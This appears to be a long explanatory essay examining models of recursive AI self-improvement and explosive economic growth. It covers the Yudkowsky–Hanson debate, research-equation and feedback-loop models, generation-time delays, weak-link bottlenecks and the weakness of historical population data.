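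Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that flatlined. A compiler, a program that translates and speeds up code, can speed itself up once but gains nothing from doing so again. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules and then stalled. Lenat thought Eurisko had too little knowledge to continue, and he spent years giving another program, Cyc, a large store of it. Hanson agreed with Lenat's explanation, but Yudkowsky counted Cyc's failure to take off as some evidence against it.

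The range of returns that give steady growth is wider than the prediction suggests. Let E be the total effort spent on improving a mind, and suppose that its intelligence is E^p. If the mind supplies its own effort, then

dE/dt = E^p

This is the growth equation with m = p. At p = ½, intelligence rises linearly, and for every value between 0 and 1, growth continues but is slower than exponential. A sharp division between stalling and exploding therefore requires another assumption, such as a minimum ability below which a system can't improve itself. If the evolutionary record was roughly linear, p is about 1 and growth is exponential, but we can't tell from fossils how short an AI's doubling time would be. Yudkowsky doubted that equations like these could describe a self-improving AI.

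### Hanson's objection to untested abstractions

Hanson objects mainly to the use of new concepts such as optimisation power and returns on cognitive reinvestment, more than to any one premise. He argues that people can easily invent concepts that seem to explain something, so they should first test them where evidence is plentiful. He wrote in 2008, "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." He later repeated the advice in *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggests looking for examples of a concept and checking which claims are true of them.

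In his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson also points out that feedback loops are not new, because one source of growth has opened up others before. He adds that innovation usually comes from a few good ideas followed by thousands of small improvements, so he doubts that a single insight would transform a machine's ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky replies that we can't show that the new feedback loop will behave like the old ones by using a concept too coarse to tell them apart.

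Hanson's rule sensibly guards against elaborate stories, but we can't use it to judge whether the familiar concepts will still work. An observer who had seen only the animals that existed before humans would have had few tested concepts for predicting cities or spacecraft. The best response is to find parts of the new theory that we can test now, such as how much faster a field advances when its researchers become more numerous, quicker or more capable.

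### The request to modellers

Yudkowsky asked modellers to start by turning each person's position into explicit curves relating investment to results, and to state which curves history rules out. They would then put the rival positions into one framework to show which assumptions lead to which forecasts. Finally, they would assign probabilities to a wide range of models and update them with historical evidence. He expected clear answers to only a few questions, such as how fast an AI near human level would be improving and whether a less capable AI could start an intelligence explosion. He did not expect models to predict when one would happen.

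When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take up these problems. He already expected the answer to be an explosion, but thought that early models might well be inconclusive. The paper does not build such models, so it gives no doubling time to compare with Hanson's.

### The turn to large-scale computing

AI's later development counts against one of Yudkowsky's main expectations. In 2013 he thought that progress in AI had mostly come from better software, and that forecasting AI from the growth of computing power was pointless. Chess programs supported his view. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power. But from about 2020, developers improved language models largely by training bigger networks on more data with far more computing power. Algorithms improved too,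 but the leading companies also had to build enormous data centres.

Large increases in computation often brought only modest gains on standard measures of prediction. This pattern fits the argument for a fizzle better than the fourfold growth of hominid brains does. But it isn't conclusive, because a modest gain on these measures can be a large gain in what a system can do.

Yudkowsky thought someone might start an intelligence explosion by giving an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms that scaled reasonably well. More hardware can also make better algorithms more valuable, so an AI already running in large data centres might gain a lot from improving its own software.

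Yudkowsky's milestones have held up less well. In his scenario, an AI that could predict the structures of proteins would soon use proteins to build tiny factories and faster computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for individual proteins in 2020, but it was a specialised system, and no such factories followed. Solving that problem was therefore a poor sign of how close the far more capable AI in his scenario was, though this doesn't refute the scenario itself.

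The speed of the loop also depends on whether improvements need new hardware. If each round needs a new data centre, the wait for construction slows growth as the late neutrons did in Fermi's reactor, and growth can be slow even when k is above 1. If AI can find large improvements that run on existing hardware, the rounds could be much shorter.

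## Growth models applied to automated AI research

Economists have since modelled the case in which every improvement runs on existing hardware. They took Charles Jones's equation for research by people, which Kremer also used in his population model, and replaced the researchers with AI systems.

### The research equation

Written as a speed instead of a percentage growth rate, Jones's equation is

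dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In models of AI research, A is usually algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of one researcher.

As before, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is ½, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. If β is 1, a team that raised efficiency by 20% a year will raise it by only 10% a year once efficiency has doubled.

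With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, so progress is slower than exponential whenever ideas get harder to find.

### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Suppose that AI does all the research. The size of the workforce then depends on the computing power C that is available to run it and on how efficiently the AI systems use that power:

L = C · A

If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

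dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the growth equation with m = 1 + λ − β. Each improvement still makes the next one harder to find, but also adds to the workforce looking for the next one. Ord notes that Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec used the same substitution much earlier, for AI systems that design faster chips.

The exponent m is above 1 exactly when r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research effort, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, one doubling of effort brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency and therefore 1.2 doublings of the AI workforce, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.8, one doubling of effort brings only 0.8 doublings of the workforce, and growth slows.

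Researchers can estimate r from past growth rates. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, the returns are high enough for an explosion once algorithms do the research. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Readers who compare papers need to check the notation. Ord writes r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is m here, while Chan and colleagues write r for λ/β. The two numbers pass 1 together but otherwise differ:

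m − 1 = β(r − 1)

For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then r is 2 but m is only 1.3. With an exponent of 1.3, each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before, rather than the 50% that an exponent of 2 would give.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the equation to estimate how quickly fully automated research would accelerate. They average earlier estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

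They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. The next takes 3.4 months, then 2.6, and so on. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency must double 8.5 times. Rounding this up to nine doublings gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

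On the same curve, infinitely many doublings take about 19 months, which is impossible. The model reaches a tenfold speed-up only two months before that point, so the result depends on the equation holding until shortly before it must fail.

The λ value of 1.40 is also unusual. It implies that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, which most versions of the model rule out. If λ were 1 and r stayed at about 1.39, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. The ratio r determines whether research accelerates, but the speed depends on the individual values of λ and β.

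A bigger difficulty is that the 17-month calculation starts from today's pace of research, so it leaves out the jump in speed when the AI workforce first arrives. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands. With λ at 1.40, a workforce a thousand times larger would immediately make research about 16,000 times faster.

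The figure of 16,000 is implausible, but the same equation produces both figures. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not hold for enormous workforces. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available. The example shows how quickly modest returns can compound, but it doesn't predict the date well.

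### The strength of a feedback loop

Real research has more feedback loops than the equation includes. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms and may also help to design chips or earn the money to buy them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for adding up such loops.

They draw each quantity as a point and each influence as an arrow. Every arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. When algorithmic efficiency is the only thing that accumulates, the strengths of the separate loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1:

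total = (efficiency → discovery) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → discovery)

Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly speeds up discovery by only 0.3%, because ideas are getting harder to find. It also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 1.2%, so the indirect effect is 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6%. The total is 0.9%, so growth slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 1.2% rises to 1.6%, the total becomes 1.1% and growth accelerates.

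Jones's equation with AI researchers is a special case. The direct effect is 1 − β and the loop through the workforce has strength λ, so the total is m = 1 + λ − β.

The rule is easier to apply than the equation because it requires only the present elasticities. The equation also requires knowing exactly how people, AI systems and computers combine in research, which Cunningham and colleagues consider poorly understood. But present elasticities limit what the rule can predict, because elasticities change. For example, if the code that runs a model on its chips is at 50% of the best possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress would speed up and then slow again, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Tasks that AI can't speed up would weaken the loop in a similar way.

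### Software, hardware and the wider economy

A feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate growth on its own can do so in combination with others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops together overcome diminishing returns.

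A simplified case with only software S and hardware H shows how this works:

dS/dt = S^0.8 · H^0.3

dH/dt = H^0.8 · S^0.3

If hardware stayed constant, software would have an exponent of 0.8 and grow more slowly than an exponential. The same would be true of hardware if software stayed constant. But if both start at the same level, they grow together, and each has an exponent of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so both grow faster than exponentially.

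When the effects are unequal, growth accelerates if the product of the two cross-effects exceeds the product of the two shortfalls from 1. Here it does, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If better software did nothing for hardware, the product of the cross-effects would be zero and both would slow down, however much hardware helped software. For larger networks, the same test requires the dominant eigenvalue of a table of elasticities to be above 1.

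In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. The 5% figure is the more interesting one because it suggests that a little automation elsewhere can matter a great deal when software research is close to the threshold for explosive growth. The six-year estimate deserves less confidence because it comes from a curve that runs to infinity.

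*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research group Forethought, gives rough odds that each of three loops would sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips. These odds are judgements, not estimates from data. Trammell and Korinek, in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), conclude that machines that do all production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

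The feedback loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest, because they depend on new chips and factories. An explosion within months would have to come mainly from software, the loop least likely to keep accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can also work inside one company. Better AI brings in revenue or investment, which buys more computers, even if the effect on GDP is too small to notice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that if developers share their improvements, AI research as a whole can accelerate even when no single developer's loop is strong enough to cause this alone.

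### Growth that outruns every exponential but stays finite

In the research equation, any m above 1 leads to infinity at some date. This comes from the choice of a power of A, as Ord's example of finite but faster-than-exponential growth shows:

dA/dt = A log A

The difference comes from how fast the doubling times shrink. In the 17-month example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the total time for all of them is finite. With A log A, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by the same amount instead of the same factor. Doubling times then shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and the total time grows without limit.

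For any rule dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date of infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) is A² and A₀ is 1, the answer is 1. If f(A) is A log A, the integral has no finite value.

Finite growth of this kind can still be extreme. In suitable units of time, a quantity A that starts at 10 and increases at a rate of A log A reaches about 520 after one unit, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

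Ord suggests how the formula might arise. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Multiplying the number of researchers by the productivity of each gives A log A. He admits that duplication or harder ideas could easily upset this balance, so on its own the example is more a warning about the mathematics than a likely forecast.

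A measured exponent above 1 is some evidence that growth will keep accelerating, but it can't establish that an explosion is under way. The measurement covers only a limited range of A, while the integral depends on the whole range up to infinity.

### Generation time

A more serious problem is that the research equation has no delays, so every gain in efficiency immediately adds AI researchers. In practice, developers have to find a better method, use it to train or adjust a model, and then put the new model to work. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, the same quantity that kept Fermi's reactor slow enough to control.

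If every round takes the same time, growth can't reach infinity at any finite date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose A starts at 1 and rises by A² in each round. It goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The equation without delays, dA/dt = A², would reach infinity by the end of the first round.

The delay makes a large difference to the 17-month example. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a developer can replace its AI researchers with better ones only every three months, and everything else in the example stays the same.

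| Months since full automation | Efficiency if gains feed back at once | Efficiency with three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.2 |
| 18 | about 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | infinite since month 19 | about 110 |

The tenfold speed-up now takes about 27 months, a delay of ten months, and efficiency at month 18 is about a hundred times lower.

A process can reach infinity in finite time only if its generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and its gains add up without limit. If each generation takes half as long as the last, adding just 1 to A per generation is enough. But if the generations take 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, no gain per generation is enough, however large, because those times have an infinite sum.

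Doubling times can hide this distinction. Suppose every round takes three months, and three successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to about three weeks, so the loop seems to be getting quicker even though the rounds are no shorter.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and better training methods take months. An AI system can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but that software contributes only a small part of its research ability, so the gains would probably run out soon. Developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, though how far this could go is uncertain. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would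 hold back progress. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the length of the development cycle also limits the acceleration once research is fast enough.

Because generation time has this floor, Ord expects accelerating growth to settle into a very fast exponential. He proposes that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

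None of this makes rapid progress safe or unlikely. The delays are a reason to doubt that growth would become infinite or follow the steepest part of the hyperbola, but not a reason to doubt that years of progress could happen in months. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year. That would meet the definition of an intelligence explosion used by Chan and colleagues.

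### Efficiency and intelligence

Yudkowsky's argument was about minds that become better at thinking. The substitution L = CA covers a narrower case, in which AI researchers become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as something like a lower limit, because developers could also make AI more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of efficiency and intelligence.

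The available measurements don't quite fit the substitution either. The number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently a finished model runs, but existing estimates of r use the efficiency of training. More efficient training lets a developer build a better model with the same computers, which makes its AI researchers better but not necessarily more numerous. To connect the two, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

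It could be too low, since many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace a single outstanding one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

Tadepalli divides progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. The tasks complement each other, so falling behind on some holds back the rest.

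If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is ½ and AI can do half of them, total research output is at most four times what people could produce alone, even with unlimited AI efficiency. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to 100 times, because all the human researchers can concentrate on the remaining tenth.

Capability alone fails for a different reason. If AI can do more tasks but runs no more efficiently, the developer must spread the same computing power over more work. Total research can never exceed what the people and the existing AI workforce supply together. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, a workforce of fixed size can't keep up.

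An explosion in this model therefore needs both parts to improve fast enough. Each has its own version of r, and the lower one determines whether an explosion happens. Tadepalli's calibration suggests that efficiency is more likely to be the constraint. An explosion can happen without AI ever doing every task, if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

This improves on counting researchers, but it doesn't fully separate quality from quantity. Within a task, better work counts as higher efficiency, so many weaker attempts can still replace one excellent attempt. Tadepalli accepts this and argues that assuming such substitution is more reasonable for one task than for research as a whole.

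Measuring capability is harder still, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The calibration assumes that an AI system can do every research task up to a certain length and none that are longer. Under this assumption, doubling the horizon cuts the share of work left to people by about 60%.

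Ord gives a reason to be careful with time horizons as a measure. If a machine goes from failing once in ten attempts to failing once in a hundred, the number of attempts between failures grows tenfold. If it never fails, that number is infinite, although its success rate has only risen from 90% to 100%. Time horizons behave in much the same way. An AI system's time horizon could become infinite while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, because the test did not cover those skills.

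Algorithmic efficiency might also explode without AI becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve with efficiency for the feedback loop to work. A computer can check quickly whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can learn a lot from its own attempts. Where results are hard to judge or good data are scarce, even unlimited efficiency might add much less. A model of algorithmic efficiency could therefore be right about AI research but a poor guide to growth in the wider economy.

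## The view that unautomated tasks hold growth down

The fastest projections for AI research assume that AI does all of it. Many economists think the tasks left to people will matter more than the tasks AI takes over, and they treat past automation as the best precedent. Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, and people have become much richer, but growth has not exploded. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to this disagreement about unautomated tasks.

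### Steady growth despite automation

US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). In that time factories mechanised, electricity spread and computers took over much of the work of clerks and typists. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that someone who foresaw this in 1970 might well have expected most workers to become obsolete.

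An early model of automation, by the economist Joseph Zeira, implies that growth should have risen:

growth of income per person = g / (1 − α)

Here g is the rate at which technology improves, and α is the share of production that machines do. If g is 1% a year and α rises from a third to two thirds, growth doubles from 1.5% to 3%.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) keeps Zeira's idea that machines take over one task after another, but assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. A task that machines can't do or speed up is then a weak link that limits total output. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although almost everything else on board worked.

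Automating a task makes its output cheaper. People don't want unlimited amounts of that output, so they spend a larger share of their income on whatever is still expensive. William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s, and economists call it the cost disease. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while many services improved slowly and took up a larger share.

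A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Let X be the output of the automated tasks, with a weight of 90%, and let Z be the output of the remaining tasks, with a weight of 10%. Combining them in a CES function with a power of −1, which makes the elasticity of substitution σ equal to ½, gives

total output = 1 / (0.9/X + 0.1/Z)

Suppose that both start at 1 and that only X grows.

| Output of automated tasks | Total output | Share of spending on automated tasks |
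|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 9 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 8% |
| unlimited | 10 | 0% |

Even unlimited output of nine tenths of the tasks raises total output only tenfold. If the automated and unautomated tasks had equal weights, total output would only double.

Growth can continue past this ceiling if machines take over more tasks. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles at about 2% a year, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks approaches zero. However, Aghion and colleagues chose this pace of automation rather than deriving it from the model, and in another of their simulations growth keeps rising. They have shown that steady growth is compatible with continual automation, but not that it is the normal result.

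Better evidence for weak links comes from spending on computers. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that the share of US business income going to computing equipment and software rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has increased enormously. We would expect this if computing is a poor substitute for everything else, because businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on a good substitute as it became cheaper.

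### Unlimited software

The ceiling depends on how much of the economy's spending goes to a group of tasks before automation. If that share is s, then unlimited output of those tasks raises total output by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI made it unlimited and free, output would rise by about 2% with σ at ½, and by less than 1% with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. They also model AI doing all the work that people now do at a computer, which they take to be half of all paid work, or a third of output. Output then rises by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, but more than triples with σ at ¾.

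These calculations hold all other inputs fixed, so they leave out one important gain. If AI did all office work, the people who used to do it could help with the remaining tasks. If all the freed workers and equipment were as productive in their new uses as in their old ones, output would rise by about 79% instead of 19%. That is probably too optimistic, since an accountant can't immediately work as an electrician, but 19% is too low for anything beyond the short run.

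### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines did in each decade. The tool listed 100 or more essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

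Jones and Tonetti combined this with official data on output, wages and capital. They split productivity growth, meaning growth in output beyond what more labour and capital would explain, into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

In private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and capital received 35% of income on average. Multiplying these figures gives about 1.3%, so the machines' faster improvement accounts for essentially all of the 1.2% annual growth in productivity. That leaves about −0.1% a year for the baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity growth.

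Replacing a worker with a machine adds almost nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti therefore ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. They estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that improving the machines further would hardly have mattered.

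That percentage depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and rises to an impossible 134% if σ is 0.5. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, since a 1950s economy with perfect looms and no computers would clearly have run into limits.

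### Projected growth

The second half of the paper turns this into a forecast. Machines now also take over research tasks, so automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers.

In the first, machines continue to improve as they have in private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. Later growth depends on the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth ultimately falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from growth figures in the coming decades which path the economy was on.

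There is also an intermediate case, in which the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Long-run growth is then

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback between output and ideas. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 and set n at 1%, which gives 19% a year. Little weight can rest on this number. With Φ at 0.90 it would be 9%, and with Φ above 1 growth would explode. If the population stopped growing, as the UN expects later this century, the same formula would give zero. The slow start is much less sensitive to these choices.

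In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect something in between. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disputes that the second is an extreme and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

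In his essay, Jones concludes that growth will accelerate substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. People may not always have to make these decisions, because AI could learn to do this mental work too. Jones adds that weak links could make the dangers of AI arrive sooner while delaying its benefits. An AI that excels only at software can't transform the economy, but someone could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory, and damage to one essential link can cause great harm.

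### How quickly the ceiling rises

The ceiling is temporary if machines can eventually do everything, and it can be very high long before then. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how high, assuming that the output of automated tasks is practically unlimited and that all freed workers and equipment move to the tasks that remain. If f is the share of tasks left, output can rise by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

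| Tasks left | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 25% | 7.2 | 16 | 100 |
| 10% | 27 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 5% | 72 | 400 | 22,000 |

The earlier ceiling of ten becomes a hundred once the workers move, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research.

Erdil and Besiroglu favour the right-hand side of this table, citing a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy. Jones and Tonetti rely on a review of such studies that arrives at 0.3, and they make a good argument that even this is an upper limit for σ. Firms can respond to expensive labour by giving more tasks to machines, so capital replaces labour more easily than one task replaces another. But in the left-hand column, a 27-fold increase is still possible with a tenth of the tasks left to people. That would be growth of 3.4% a year if spread over a century, or 39% a year over ten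 years.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5 and the same assumptions, output grows by 2% a year for ever if machines take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year. If they take over 1% of the *original* tasks each year, growth starts at 2% but reaches 4% when half the tasks are left and 20% when a tenth are left. Automating the last tasks raises output the most, because each remaining task holds back the whole economy.

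History looks like the first pattern. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 45% in 1975, 28% in 2000 and 19% in 2023, a decline of 1.6% to 1.9% a year in each period. But past machines were built for particular tasks, and each new task needed a new invention. A general AI system might take over many tasks at once, in which case the historical rate would be a poor guide.

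An economy can go through the largest jump in its history before it hits a ceiling. Even the tenfold rise in the first example would be extraordinary if it came quickly. At 2% a year, output takes 116 years to grow tenfold. To do so in eight years, it would have to grow by 33% a year, about twice as fast as China's economy grew in its best years.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that most new technologies leave growth unchanged, and they would not expect even cheap fusion power to cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI because it could replace labour, and they judge it "very unlikely" that the historical precedent would prevent explosive growth if AI could do most or all work. They consider slow automation a more serious objection, but still think it "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They think full automation would come at most 30 to 40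 years after AI first has a noticeable effect on the economy.

They are less sure of the table above than of their other arguments, for three reasons. Nobody knows what share of tasks AI would leave to people. The gains could be spread over so many decades that growth never looked explosive. And the output of automated tasks would not really be unlimited. If AI supplied only nine times as much labour as people already do, output could rise at most tenfold even if AI did everything. They also say the bottleneck objection would probably succeed if AI systems were unreliable enough to need constant human supervision. People might then keep a quarter of all tasks, and with σ at a third, output could rise only eightfold.

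This is a reasonable assessment of what happens once AI can do nearly everything. It is less informative about the years before that, when Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration is more plausible.

### Weak links in AI research

AI research may have fewer weak links than the economy as a whole, because most of the work happens on computers and doesn't include tasks like calming a confused patient or rewiring a building. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61 for research tasks. If people still do a tenth of the tasks, research output can then reach at most about 370 times what people could produce alone, compared with 27 times at Jones and Tonetti's value.

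But research has its own bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues list good data, computing power for experiments, and people's judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing.

Even if research accelerated and an intelligence explosion were well under way, growth in economic output could still look ordinary at first. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves its own thinking without limit while physical tasks remain essential. Output then rises only modestly, unless the AI also finds ways to make physical work far more productive. No amount of intelligence could remove some physical limits, such as the cap that the laws of thermodynamics place on the efficiency of power stations. Power stations have improved only modestly since the Second World War, while computers have become about 100 billion times faster.

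## Do the historical data show separate jumps or one accelerating curve?

Economists who expect weak links to hold growth down can cite 150 years of decent statistics. Hanson's growth modes and Kremer's loop between people and ideas rest on a far longer record that consists mostly of guesses. The two models differ most over the farming era. In Hanson's model, the growth rate stayed roughly constant between the spread of farming and the rise of industry, while in Kremer's it rose slowly throughout. To choose between them, we would need to know whether population grew faster around AD 1000 than around 3000 BC.

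### How scholars estimate ancient populations

Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, finds that all the long-run series for world population rest on educated guesses. Geneticists can infer when populations expanded by estimating when present-day mutations arose, and archaeologists can count the bones, tools and pots that survive from each period, but neither method is good enough to estimate world totals over thousands of years. Most of the series draw on McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas, which based its estimates for the period before 10,000 BC partly on the population density of modern gorillas.

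Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how they arrived at their figures for individual countries. For Burma, they cite only a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871, yet they give its population back to 400 BC. They often seem to have picked a round number for growth and worked out the population from it. For example, England gains 750,000 people both from 1600 to 1650 and from 1650 to 1700. For 35% of countries, they assume the same growth between AD 1 and AD 1000. Elsewhere they seem to have based population on how many people they judged a country's economy could support, which makes their figures a poor measure of how that economy was doing.

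Their world total for AD 1 matters most here because a lower figure makes growth slower before that date and faster after it, and Hanson's and Kremer's models differ on how growth in the two periods compares. They defended their total partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they believed everyone accepted, so we can't use it to find out which curve is right.

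Other datasets provide little independent check on the atlas. Kremer took most of his figures from it, the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on it for the years before 1500, and the widely used HYDE database is almost identical to it until the mid-twentieth century. Newberry doubts that any of the main datasets is truly independent of the rest. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer's 37 periods and the 54 points behind Hanson's fit therefore contain far fewer separate observations than they seem to. Adding up many countries doesn't solve this, because errors from shared assumptions don't cancel the way independent errors tend to.

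Nobody measured incomes in most of the world before 1800, so early output figures are these population figures multiplied by an assumed income per head. Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, published several versions. In one, he followed Maddison and held income per head constant near subsistence before 1500. In his own version, he estimated earlier incomes from the relationship between population and income in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so the early figures reflect a pattern from the industrial era.

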